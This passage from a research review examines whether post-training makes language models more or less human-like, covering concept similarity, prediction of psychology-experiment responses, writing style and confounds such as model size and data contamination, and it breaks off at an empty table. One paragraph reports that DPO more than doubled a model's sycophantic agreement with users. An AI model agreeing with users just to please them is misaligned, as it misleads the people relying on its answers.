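In the second task, models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, for ten animals and ten American politicians. The researchers grouped participants by their answers, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. If some people consistently compare penguins with other birds and others compare them with sea animals, the algorithm should find two concepts of a penguin. The researchers measured diversity as the estimated probability that a population has more than one concept of a thing. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most models it was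 very low, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

Models with preference training scored lower on both tasks, and both differences were statistically significant. The estimated effect on the colour measure was −0.495, which looks small. If it is in the same units as the human score of 15.82, it is about 3 per cent of that score. All the models scored well below people on colours, and preference training accounts for little of that gap. The estimated effect on the probability of several concepts was −0.079, a drop of about 8 percentage points, which is substantial compared with 43 per cent for people's concepts of animals.

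The researchers also tried to make the simulated participants more varied by raising the temperature or by adding text to the prompt. Descriptions of a person's race, home town and job increased variety less than random sentences from Wikipedia or the same sentences with the words scrambled. None of these methods produced human-like variety. In the similarity task, simulated participants disagreed with each other at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements rarely formed consistent groups.

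### Whose preferences?

The study can't settle what human feedback does, as a list of its model pairs shows. The last two columns show whether both models gave enough valid answers to be kept.

| Without preference training | With it | Whose preferences | Colours | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | AI | both kept | both kept |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI | both kept | both kept |
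| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI | both kept | both kept |
| Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | AI | one dropped | both kept |
| Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat | people | one dropped | one dropped |

Llama 2 Chat is the only model here that learned from human raters. The researchers had nothing to compare it with, because they had to drop its base version from both tasks for giving too many invalid answers. They could have used its instruction-tuned predecessor instead, but Meta never released that model.

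The other pairs aren't perfect either. OpenChat had already been through a form of reinforcement learning before its developers turned it into Starling. The Gemma pair sometimes went against the trend, with the preference-trained version being more varied. Tülu 2 is probably the cleanest pair, because the DPO version adds a single training stage to the other model, but it counts only in the similarity task.

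Some later work cites the study as evidence for more than it tested. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) includes it among evidence that both human and AI feedback reduce conceptual diversity. The paper also cites Mohammadi (2024), in which RLHF made a model's token choices more predictable and its texts more alike. That finding is closer to our question, but it concerns generated text in general, not stable differences between people's concepts.

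In theory, human raters should have a similar effect, because RLHF exaggerates the majority's preference whether the raters are people or models. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), RLHF can raise the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. At the 10th power, if 60 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before RLHF, the model will give that answer 98 per cent of the time.

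### Typical answers without the variety

A model that always gives the most common answer can match people's answers more often than people match each other's. Suppose that 40 per cent of people respond to "dog" with "cat", 30 per cent with "bone", 20 per cent with "bark" and 10 per cent with "walk". A model that reproduces these proportions exactly will match a randomly chosen person 30 per cent of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A model that always answers "cat" will match 40 per cent of the time. If researchers score models by how often they match people, the second model will score higher, even though its answers have none of the variety of people's answers.

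Xiao and colleagues found something like this. They used each network to estimate how closely related pairs of words are and compared the estimates with three sets of people's ratings. GPT-4o's network matched the ratings as well as the one built from human associations on all three sets, and Llama's did so on one. Yet the models' responses to each cue varied less than people's. Their entropy was about 2.9 bits lower, which is roughly the difference between 70 equally common responses and ten. Relatedness depends mainly on the common associations, so a model can lose most of the rare ones without making its estimates much worse.

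The models' responses also differed less between groups than people's did, even though each prompt gave the age, sex and education of a real participant. Associations from people with a bachelor's degree were 0.31 bits more varied than those from people who had only finished high school. When GPT-4o was given the same participants' details, the difference was 0.05 bits, and Llama showed no detectable difference.

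The similarity studies of base and tuned models mostly measured agreement with typical human judgements, pooled from thousands of people or decided by a majority. Their results can therefore be right even if preference training also makes answers more uniform. Whether a model has become more human-like depends on the scoring method. A model that always responds to "dog" with "cat" gets a perfect score for matching the most common human response. It scores very badly on the probability it gives to each person's response, because it gives zero probability to the responses of the 60 per cent of people who say something else.

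## Why does the largest behavioural test find less resemblance after post-training?

Binz and colleagues scored language models on how much probability they gave to the responses of 208,021 people. They found that post-trained models predicted people's behaviour slightly worse than their base models did in almost every comparison. The study of 77 models, by contrast, had found that post-training brings models' concept maps closer to people's.

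### Transcripts of psychology experiments

The data come from Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from hundreds of experiments. Binz and colleagues put out a call on social media, and researchers sent in results from studies of gambling, memory, moral dilemmas, language and many other topics. The collection is about three and a half times the size of its predecessor, Psych-101.

Each participant's session becomes a single text containing the instructions, everything the person saw and everything they answered. In one of these transcripts, the participant has to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't. They correctly press R for "descentmajor" and "bunkpunk", then wrongly press R for "seaplane".

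A model processes this text from the beginning, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each key the participant pressed. A model scores lower if it assigns a high probability to the correct answer for "seaplane", because the participant got that word wrong. But the text also includes the participant's earlier answers, so a model can adjust its predictions to the participant's habits, such as rejecting real words too readily.

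The score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the person's response). Lower scores are better. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.65 scores:

−(0.7 × ln 0.65 + 0.3 × ln 0.35) = 0.62

These are the scores of five possible models:

| Probability given to A | Negative log-likelihood | How often the model's favoured answer matches a person's |
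|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | no favoured answer |
| 0.45 | 0.74 | 30% |
| 0.98 | 1.19 | 70% |

The model that gives A a probability of 0.98 favours the same answer as the one that gives it 0.65, but scores far worse. It also scores worse than a coin toss or a model that slightly favours the less popular answer. This is because each person who chooses B adds 3.91 to the overconfident model's total, compared with 1.05 for the model that gives A 0.65.

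### Small losses in almost every comparison

Binz and colleagues compared post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their base models. They calculated Cohen's d (the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation) for each experiment and averaged the results. Resemblance to humans fell by an average of 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after training on images.

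These effects are tiny, since psychologists usually call even a d of 0.2 small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. But the result is hard to dismiss because it is consistent across three model families, many model sizes and every kind of post-training tested.

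The loss has also grown across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The gap between the instruction-tuned models and their base models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't mean that Qwen3.5's assistants predict people worse than Qwen2's. Binz and colleagues think that newer post-training methods are widening the gap. That is plausible, but these are one company's models, and Alibaba changed more than post-training between generations.

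Every type of experiment showed a loss. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives average losses of 0.18 for psycholinguistics, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in psycholinguistics because they learned to predict human language. The loss in reasoning fits their argument that training for correct answers overwrites human errors.

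Telling the models about the participant hardly helped. The researchers put an interview before each transcript with details such as the person's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This changed the predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 in units of d, and it made no more difference in developmental studies, where age affects behaviour. A person's earlier answers may reveal more about them than their age does.

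### More than overconfidence

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so overconfidence could explain the whole drop in resemblance, as in the worked example. Binz and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy, or how often each model's favoured answer was the one the person gave. A model that had only become more confident, for example by raising an answer's probability from 0.65 to 0.98, would keep the same favoured answer and so the same accuracy. In experiments with a fixed set of options, accuracy fell too, so post-training must have changed which answers the models favoured.

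Overconfidence probably still accounts for part of the loss of resemblance, though the accuracy check doesn't show how much. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), post-training made confident wrong answers far more common in all five matched pairs, across 22,267 factual questions. Researchers could measure the effect of overconfidence by flattening each post-trained model's probabilities before scoring them, which might lower a probability of 0.98 to about 0.70. Any remaining loss would have another cause.

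The assistants, especially the Qwen3 models, did worse when Binz and colleagues used chat templates instead of the plain transcripts behind the main results. So the missing templates don't seem to have made the test unfair to assistants.

### Games with and without a history

The closest thing to a replication covers a narrower range of behaviour but more models. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation. For each pair and each type of game, the researchers checked which model's probabilities correlated better with what people did. They left out pairs in which either model often failed to give a valid answer or neither predicted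 people well.

The base model won 213 of the 235 comparisons. When both models received identical prompts, it still won about five times as often as it lost, whether or not the prompts used the chat template. Because this score penalises overconfidence much less than negative log-likelihood does, these results support the view that overconfidence isn't the whole problem.

Post-trained models did better, however, when there was no history to take into account:

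| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games with only one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. Post-training rewards answers that raters approve of, so it pushes a model towards sensible and fair choices. In one-round games, people often make the textbook choice. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' were (0.41 against 0.28).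 Over several rounds, people bluff, bear grudges and return favours, so the textbook choice predicts their behaviour less well.

The same results could mean that base models are better at learning from what a player has already done. Shapira and colleagues leave open which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage. The answer matters for Psych-201 because its transcripts contain each participant's whole history. If base models are ahead mainly because they adapt better to an individual, their lead should shrink or disappear on the first response in each transcript, which anyone with the dataset could check.

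Psych-201 includes some of the same games, both repeated and one-round. If post-training has opposite effects on the two kinds, as Shapira and colleagues found, that could help explain why the average loss for economic games is so small.

*Should we train LLMs to be human*, a response to Binz and colleagues, raises the question of whether a model that behaves less like people also understands them less. An assistant given a transcript might try to do the task well, even if it could predict the participant's mistakes when asked to. Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, and the base models still beat the assistants in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. So at least in these games, the assistants weren't just misunderstanding what the researchers wanted.

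In contrast, *CogBench*, an earlier study by a team that included Binz, found that RLHF and larger size both improved models' performance and made their behaviour more like people's. The 2024 study tested 40 models on ten measures of behaviour from seven psychology experiments. Its result may be because people are reasonably good at such tasks, so an incompetent model becomes more like them as it improves. A more capable model has less room to become humanlike in this way, and it makes more of the mistakes people make, which further training could remove.

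*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models are very good at predicting individual people, while models trained on behavioural data are better at matching how answers vary across a population. This is consistent with Binz and colleagues' results, because the base models behind the commercial assistants may have predicted people even better. Outsiders can't test those base models.

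### Training on what people actually do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, had already shown that further training can improve predictions of people. They made a model called Centaur by training the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on the 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in Psych-101. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. As in instruction tuning, training scored only the model's predictions of the responses, but here the responses were the choices people had made, including bad ones.

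On participants it hadn't seen, Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58, where lower is better. Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama. Centaur also did better on unfamiliar experiments. It scored 0.51 to Llama's 0.63 on a task that had the same structure as one in its training data but a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. On logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of training, it scored 1.65 to Llama's 1.92.

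When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur again on tasks from Psych-201 that it hadn't trained on, it matched people's behaviour better than its base model did, by a d of 0.28. That gain is about two and a half times as large as the average loss from instruction tuning. Centaur's training is so similar in form to instruction tuning that the difference must come largely from the answers the model learned to give. Post-training can make a model more like people, as it did here, but it makes a model less like them when developers train it on answers that are better than the ones people would give.

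The size of Centaur's advantage is uncertain, since the standard error was 0.10. Some of the advantage may come from training on this kind of transcript. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also discusses how much of Centaur's success reflects human cognition and how much reflects learning specific to the dataset.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, raise a more basic problem with the score. A model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. The person sticks with the first machine until a few losses make them switch. A model that always expects them to repeat their last choice will be right almost every time, except at the switch. If the same model has to play the game itself, it will keep choosing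 the first machine long after it has become the worse one.

Centaur had a milder version of this problem. Namazova and colleagues simulated players using a standard learning rule, then had models predict the players' choices and also play the game themselves. Centaur predicted the choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, but it was worse at switching when it played, and in some runs it never switched. The Llama model was apparently the instruction-tuned version, so an assistant behaved more like the simulated players even though it predicted them less well.

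Two teams disagree about another gambling task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. The 2025 Centaur paper reports that Centaur explored about as much as people did when it played by itself, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more turns. Both teams agree that playing is a different and harder test than predicting people's choices. Psych-201's main results are all about prediction, so they can't show whether base models acting on their own would behave more like people than assistants would.

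In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Good predictions don't show that a model reaches its answers as people do. Centaur's internal vectors provide some evidence of such a resemblance, though. They predicted the brain activity of people performing the magic-carpet task, or an abstract version of it, better than Llama's did. For people reading sentences, the improvement was only 0.007 in correlation and barely significant.

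### Prose that drifts from human writing

Post-training also makes models write less like people. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, base and post-trained models continued the same human-written openings to news articles, essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. For each word in a continuation, the researchers found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, these runs were longest on average in the human originals, shorter in the base models' text and shortest in the post-trained models' text.

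Software for detecting AI writing showed a much bigger difference. The most accurate detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. The second figure probably makes the base models' writing look more human than it is, because detector makers have had far more assistant prose to learn from than base-model prose.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked the drift through successive stages of training. They gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* and compared the continuations with the originals.

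| | People | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variety of style across stories | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Human writers stay on a subject for a while and then jump to another. The models moved between subjects in more even steps, and became more regular after both instruction tuning (SFT) and DPO. Their style also became less like that of the human writers. RLVR had little effect. The change from the base model to SFT is harder to interpret than the change from SFT to DPO, because the researchers also switched from a plain opening to a chat prompt with instructions.

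The base model didn't closely resemble people either. Its style varied six times as much across stories as theirs did. Instruction tuning brought this variety closer to the human level, but DPO then reduced it too far. The base model was also melodramatic, with conflict in about 47 per cent of its sentences, compared with 20 per cent in the originals and 7.5 per cent after all the post-training. Post-training therefore moved the share of conflict closer to the human level, from 27 points too high to 12.5 points too low. It left the share of neutral sentences about as far away as before, going from 16 points too low to 16 points too high. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that post-training left the emotional content further from people's than before.

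A similar change appears in conversation. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often a reply reuses grammatical structures from the message before it. Base models did this about as often as people or somewhat more, while every instruction-tuned model did it clearly more often than people. Much of the excess arose because the tuned models' replies contained more of these structures regardless of the previous message.

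Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disagrees that post-training is responsible. He counted 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and found no statistically significant difference between base and tuned models in any of four matched pairs. But in three of the pairs, the tuned model overused these features more than the base model did, by 138 to 1,194 per cent. The significance test was unlikely to detect this increase because a few features varied so much. In the tuned OLMo model, headings were about 2,100 times as common as in human text and accounted for more than four fifths of the average overuse. His results are better evidence that base models already have odd stylistic habits than that post-training adds none.

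All these changes are in how models write. A model can stop using semicolons and start using too many headings without any change in how similar it rates lizards and snakes.

### Concepts and human feedback

Most of Psych-201 doesn't test knowledge structure either. In the largest group of new experiments, people learn by trial and error which options give the best rewards. A model could predict these choices badly and still organise animals and tools the way people do.

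Some of the experiments are more relevant. Five of the 16 new psycholinguistic experiments in Psych-201 collect similarity judgements or word associations, and the older data include odd-one-out choices, such as between a piecrust, a game and a bracelet. Psycholinguistics had the largest loss, but that average of 0.18 combines similarity judgements with tasks such as judging grammar and working out what a speaker is hinting at. Binz and colleagues don't report the similarity experiments separately, so it isn't clear whether post-training made those predictions worse.

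Even if a model scored worse on similarity judgements, its concept map might not be less human. Suppose 70 per cent of people say a penguin is more like a finch than a whale, and post-training raises a model's probability for "finch" from 0.65 to 0.98. Its negative log-likelihood almost doubles, which counts as a worse score. But a map built from the model's typical choices would still place the penguin nearer the finch, as the human map does. The same model could therefore do better in the study of 77 models and worse in this one.

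The format of the questions may also contribute to the conflict. In the 77-model study, each question was asked on its own, and some base models apparently had trouble answering. A Psych-201 transcript includes the person's earlier answers, so after the first few, a model has examples to follow. Base models should therefore have much less trouble with the format. That leaves post-training less room to help by teaching them to answer questions, but it still affects which answers they favour and how confidently.

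The study doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from that of other post-training. Binz and colleagues mention RLHF as a possible reason for the loss in psycholinguistics, but the models they call instruction-tuned had generally been through preference training or other reinforcement learning in addition to instruction tuning, and the average of 0.11 reflects the combined effect. The loss was largest for reasoning models, whose distinctive training rewards correct answers rather than answers people like, which suggests that human feedback isn't the only cause.

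*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) separates the stages of training, but it measures something narrower, whether models can produce answers in specified proportions. It measures their errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to match the target. A model that should say A 70 per cent of the time but says it 98 per cent has a distance of 0.28.

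| OLMo 2 | Distance from target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | – |
| After SFT | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Instruction tuning reduced the resemblance almost as much as preference training did, and the preferences for OLMo 2 came from GPT-4o. The same study found that post-training increased the distance by 0.26 in Mistral 7B but by only 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had RLHF, while Mistral, according to its developer, had supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. Even without RLHF, then, models can evidently become much worse at reproducing a range of answers.

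## Could model size or training data explain the differences?

A group of tuned models can resemble people more than a group of base models even if tuning has no effect. Suppose that resemblance depends only on size, with a score of 0.20 for models with 1 billion parameters (1B), 0.30 at 7B and 0.40 at 70B. A researcher tests these six models:

| | Sizes | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1B, 1B, 7B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.23 |
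| Tuned | 1B, 7B, 70B | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30 |

The tuned models are ahead by 0.07 only because they are larger. If they happened to have more high-quality training data, that could also give them a lead that wrongly appears to come from the tuning.

### Matched pairs and regression

Comparing each tuned model with its own base model removes the problem, because the two have the same size and pretraining data. In the example, the 1B and 7B pairs show no difference, and the researcher leaves out the 70B model because there is no base version to compare it with. Therefore, neither size nor pretraining data can explain why the tuned models in the 18 matched pairs from the 77-model study scored 0.14 higher on average.

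The drawback of matched pairs is that they exclude every model whose developer has not released the base version. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olmo 3*, their account of the Allen Institute's model family, that Alibaba released no base version of Qwen3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size.

Regression can use all six models because it estimates the effects of size and tuning together, but how well it corrects for size depends on how accurately it describes the effect of size. In the example, the estimated effect of tuning is almost exactly zero if the researcher enters the logarithm of each model's size. The estimate is 0.01 if the researcher enters the plain number of parameters, because the scores don't rise in a straight line with that number.

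The regression also can't correct for factors that nobody recorded. Studdiford and colleagues left the amount of training text blank for most of the models they list, and they couldn't assess what kinds of text the models had learned from. They repeated the regression on 10,000 random subsets of 50 models and got similar results, so a few unusual models probably didn't produce the effect of tuning. But any unrecorded difference between base and tuned models would also be present in the subsets.

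Even in matched pairs, size can change how much tuning helps. These are some of the Procrustes R² scores from the same study:

| Family | Size | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| | 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| | 12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| | 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B | 0.123 | 0.168 (SFT only) |
| | 7B | 0.179 | 0.241 |
| | 13B | 0.299 | 0.414 |
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | 3B | 0.103 | 0.265 |
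| | 11B | 0.095 | 0.302 |

Tuning did not improve the smallest Gemma 3 model but added about 0.3 to each of the others. A 1B model from AMD also barely changed, from 0.113 to 0.108. The average gain therefore depends on which model sizes researchers include, and they could miss the effect if they tested only very small models.

### Size without feedback

The 27B base version of Gemma 3 did not resemble people more than the 4B base version did. This could be because the models had trouble answering the questions, but Linhardt and colleagues also found that scores from vectors were identical for the 0.5B and 7B base versions of Qwen2.5.

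Across all 77 models, size had a correlation of 0.45 with resemblance to people, but it explained no additional variation once the regression included the models' other features. Those features included layer width, which did predict resemblance. Because layer width accounts for much of a model's size, the regression doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

Two comparisons at the extremes of size show that being large doesn't guarantee a high score and may not be necessary for one. Several open models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models.

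The best-known evidence that size does matter comes from Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) at the University of Copenhagen. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, they compared 21 models with WikiData, a public database of facts. They used maps that other researchers' algorithms had made from WikiData, in which directly linked entries lie close together.

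The test covered 20,000 common English words. The researchers used 16,000 of them to fit a model's map to the WikiData map by the Procrustes method. They then applied the same transformation to the other 4,000 words and checked whether each landed near its own WikiData entry. Guessing would put the right entry among the 50 nearest 1.25 per cent of the time. For the best model, an embedding model from OpenAI, the figure was more than 60 per cent.

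Larger models usually did better within each of the four families. The trend was upwards in every setting for OPT and Pythia, in about 90 per cent of settings for BERT and in about 80 per cent for GPT. OPT and Pythia are base models, so human feedback cannot explain their improvement.

The researchers also used a version of RSA, but its results are harder to interpret. They measured the cosine similarity between two lists of distances, and distances are never negative, so even maps that disagree can score highly. For example, the distances 1, 2 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with 3, 2 and 1. The word-matching test doesn't have this problem.

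WikiData is also a questionable stand-in for people. It contains what Christiansen and colleagues call "collective, institutional knowledge", such as which country a city is in, but not the association people make between "cat" and "meow". Larger models store more facts, which should help them match a database of facts. Matching people's judgments of everyday objects takes far less knowledge, which may be why FastText did so well. The conference version has a more cautious title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*.

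More recently, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* also concluded that predicting text is enough to produce human-like structure without feedback, and that a word's relations to other words stay much the same across contexts. Models trained on different text may learn skills in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when models first reached 80 per cent accuracy on simple tasks, such as copying. The order in which Amber learned these tasks correlated at 0.82 to 0.88 with the order in OLMo 2 models, which other developers had trained on different text. However, two models could learn skills in the same order but arrange concepts differently.

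### What vision models add

In image recognition, model size made almost no difference to how well models matched human judgements. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the odd-one-out judgements from THINGS. In each set of three pictures, the model's choice was the one left after pairing the two with the most similar vectors. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no model could match more than about 67 per cent.

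The researchers compared groups of models that differed in only one respect. When models shared a design but had different training objectives, how closely they matched people varied widely. Those with the same objective matched people about equally well across different designs, even when some were much better at recognising images. The number of parameters was unrelated to how closely a model matched people.

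Training data also mattered. Models trained on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied collections, resembled people more. But more pictures alone didn't seem to help. The researchers used some of the human choices to fit an adjustment to each model's vectors, then tested it on other objects. With this adjustment, the models trained on captioned pictures all scored between 60 and 61.5 per cent, whether they were trained on 400 million pictures or 6.6 billion.

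These results make it more plausible that RLHF could reorganise concepts, since RLHF changes a model's objective. But the comparison is loose, because the vision models were trained on their objectives from the start, while RLHF comes at the end of training. The kind of feedback also matters. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes a 2023 follow-up in which Muttenthaler's team trained vision models on people's odd-one-out choices. The models became more like people and better at other visual tasks. Those choices were direct judgements of similarity, whereas RLHF raters judge whether an answer is good.

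### Secret ingredients

For most language models, outsiders can't examine the effect of training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 base models or groups of models against 24 requirements. For 27 of these, developers had released the weights but not the data. They disclosed how much text they had used for 23 of the 27, but gave an adequate breakdown by subject for none of the 27. Newer releases weren't reliably better documented. For example, Meta named its sources and their proportions for the first Llama, but not for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1.

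The mix of training data could matter a great deal. Ettinger and colleagues trained copies of the same model on 100 billion tokens from different mixtures. The copy trained on a mixture rich in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science. The copy trained on a mixture rich in general questions and web pages scored 27.5 on mathematics and 78.1 on the multiple-choice questions. These copies had the same size, design and amount of training, so a regression with only those three features would treat them as identical.

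Differences in model size or pretraining data could bias the results in either direction when researchers compare base models from some families with tuned models from others. They can't explain a difference between a base model and its own tuned version, because size and pretraining data are the same for both. But they could affect how much a model gains from tuning, which may be one reason the gains vary so much between families.

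### Base models that have already seen instructions

Many recent base models have learned from instruction-like data as well as ordinary text. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of instruction data, reports that developers add conversations resembling instructions to the last phase of pretraining. Liu and colleagues included the whole Tülu 3 instruction dataset in the 58 billion tokens of Instella's second pretraining stage.

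Ettinger and colleagues trained one copy of an Olmo 3 model on a mixture that included instructions and worked reasoning, and another on the same amount of text without them. Before any post-training, the first copy did better in every group of tests. It averaged 50.7, compared with 48.8 for the second, and scored 48.7 in mathematics, compared with 43.1.

This makes base and tuned models look more alike than they otherwise would. Whether instructions make a model more or less like people, the base model has already undergone part of that change, so comparing a matched pair will underestimate the full effect. Binz and colleagues' finding of a wider gap in each new generation of Qwen models is therefore more striking, since newer base models have probably seen more instructions.

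### Practice on the test

Tuning data can also contain the kind of question that researchers later use as a test, which would favour tuned models. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models made from LLaMA, for examples of standard classification tasks. Both models did better than LLaMA on tasks with more than one example in the data. A few odd-one-out puzzles in the tuning data might similarly improve a model's performance on triplets without changing its concepts.

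*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, in which researchers train every model on the task before comparing the models. On reasoning tasks, the results depended heavily on which training questions the researchers chose. For similarity judgments, the training questions would also have to avoid teaching the models what people think. For example, asking whether 12 is closer to 14 or to 90 would teach the format without teaching anything about concepts such as lizards.

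### Answers from other models

A model tuned on answers written by another model may become more human-like only because its teacher was. Human feedback would then look effective even though the tuned model had received none. A teacher with repetitive answers could instead make the tuned model less human-like by reducing the variety of its answers. Shared teachers also make model families less independent, so ten matched pairs that all learned from GPT-4o are weaker evidence than ten with separate sources of data.

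The source of the preferences affects what a model learns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often OLMo 3 7B agrees with users to please them, and found that the rate more than doubled after DPO. When the researchers repeated DPO with only part of the data, pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less of this behaviour than pairs built from large and small Qwen models' answers, although neither set was designed to teach it.

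Preference training can also raise a model's scores when imitating the same teacher lowers them. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model to imitate the large Qwen model's answers, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to train it to prefer those answers to the small model's, the average rose to 72.9. The gain came from the contrast between the two models' answers, which no human had judged.

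Even the last stage of Olmo 3's training uses subjective scores as well as verifiable answers. About a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning model were general chat, and another language model scored the replies. A researcher who treated this stage as pure RLVR would fail to separate the effects of two kinds of feedback.

### Memorised norms

Psychologists publish their norms, the tables of people's typical answers, and a model's training data may include them. That could help the model give human-like ratings without having human-like concepts.

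Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality and values. In one test, they removed the key word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it. The models got 39 per cent right on average. GPT-5 got 79 per cent, and its smallest version, GPT-5 nano, got 34 per cent.

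In another test, the models had to write out an item given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Their answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items. A short definition of the trait being measured scored 0.32, so the typical model showed no sign of having memorized the wording. GPT-5 scored 0.56 and had probably memorized some of the wording. Han and colleagues conclude that most of the models are contaminated, but the evidence is much stronger for the leading ones.

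They also found that larger models tend to have memorised the questionnaires better, so contamination could make size look more important than it is. Both models in a matched pair were pretrained on the same norms, but the tuned model may be better at retrieving them when prompted, which would exaggerate the benefit of tuning. Most norms are averages, so memorising them would bring a model closer to the typical person without adding variety.

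The questionnaires in this study contain no similarity judgements or word ratings. A table of average ratings, like the ratings Xu and colleagues compared with GPT-4's, should be easier to memorise than millions of odd-one-out choices. Still, recent models evidently memorise a lot. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that aren't in the prompt.

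Training a model on a test's questions doesn't always improve its score. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on data that contained benchmark questions and another on data with those questions removed. The first did better on some tests, including a reading test called DROP. But it did slightly worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though its training data included all of those problems. One explanation is that the problems in the training data were in a different format from those in the test. Researchers can avoid the question of whether a model was trained on the test items by collecting new human judgements, on unpublished sets of items, after the model's training has ended.

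### Isolating human feedback

A decisive experiment would give copies of one base model different kinds of further training in equal amounts. Preference training usually follows instruction tuning, so the experiment needs two steps.

In the first step, one copy continues to learn from plain text while another learns from instructions. In the second, the researchers make four copies of the instruction-tuned model. One gets more instructions, and the other three get preference training on the same prompts and pairs of answers. These three copies differ only in whether people, an AI judge or a coin toss picks the better answer. The coin-toss copy shows how much preference training changes a model when the preferences contain no information.

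Here are three invented sets of results:

| | Plain text | More instructions | AI preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
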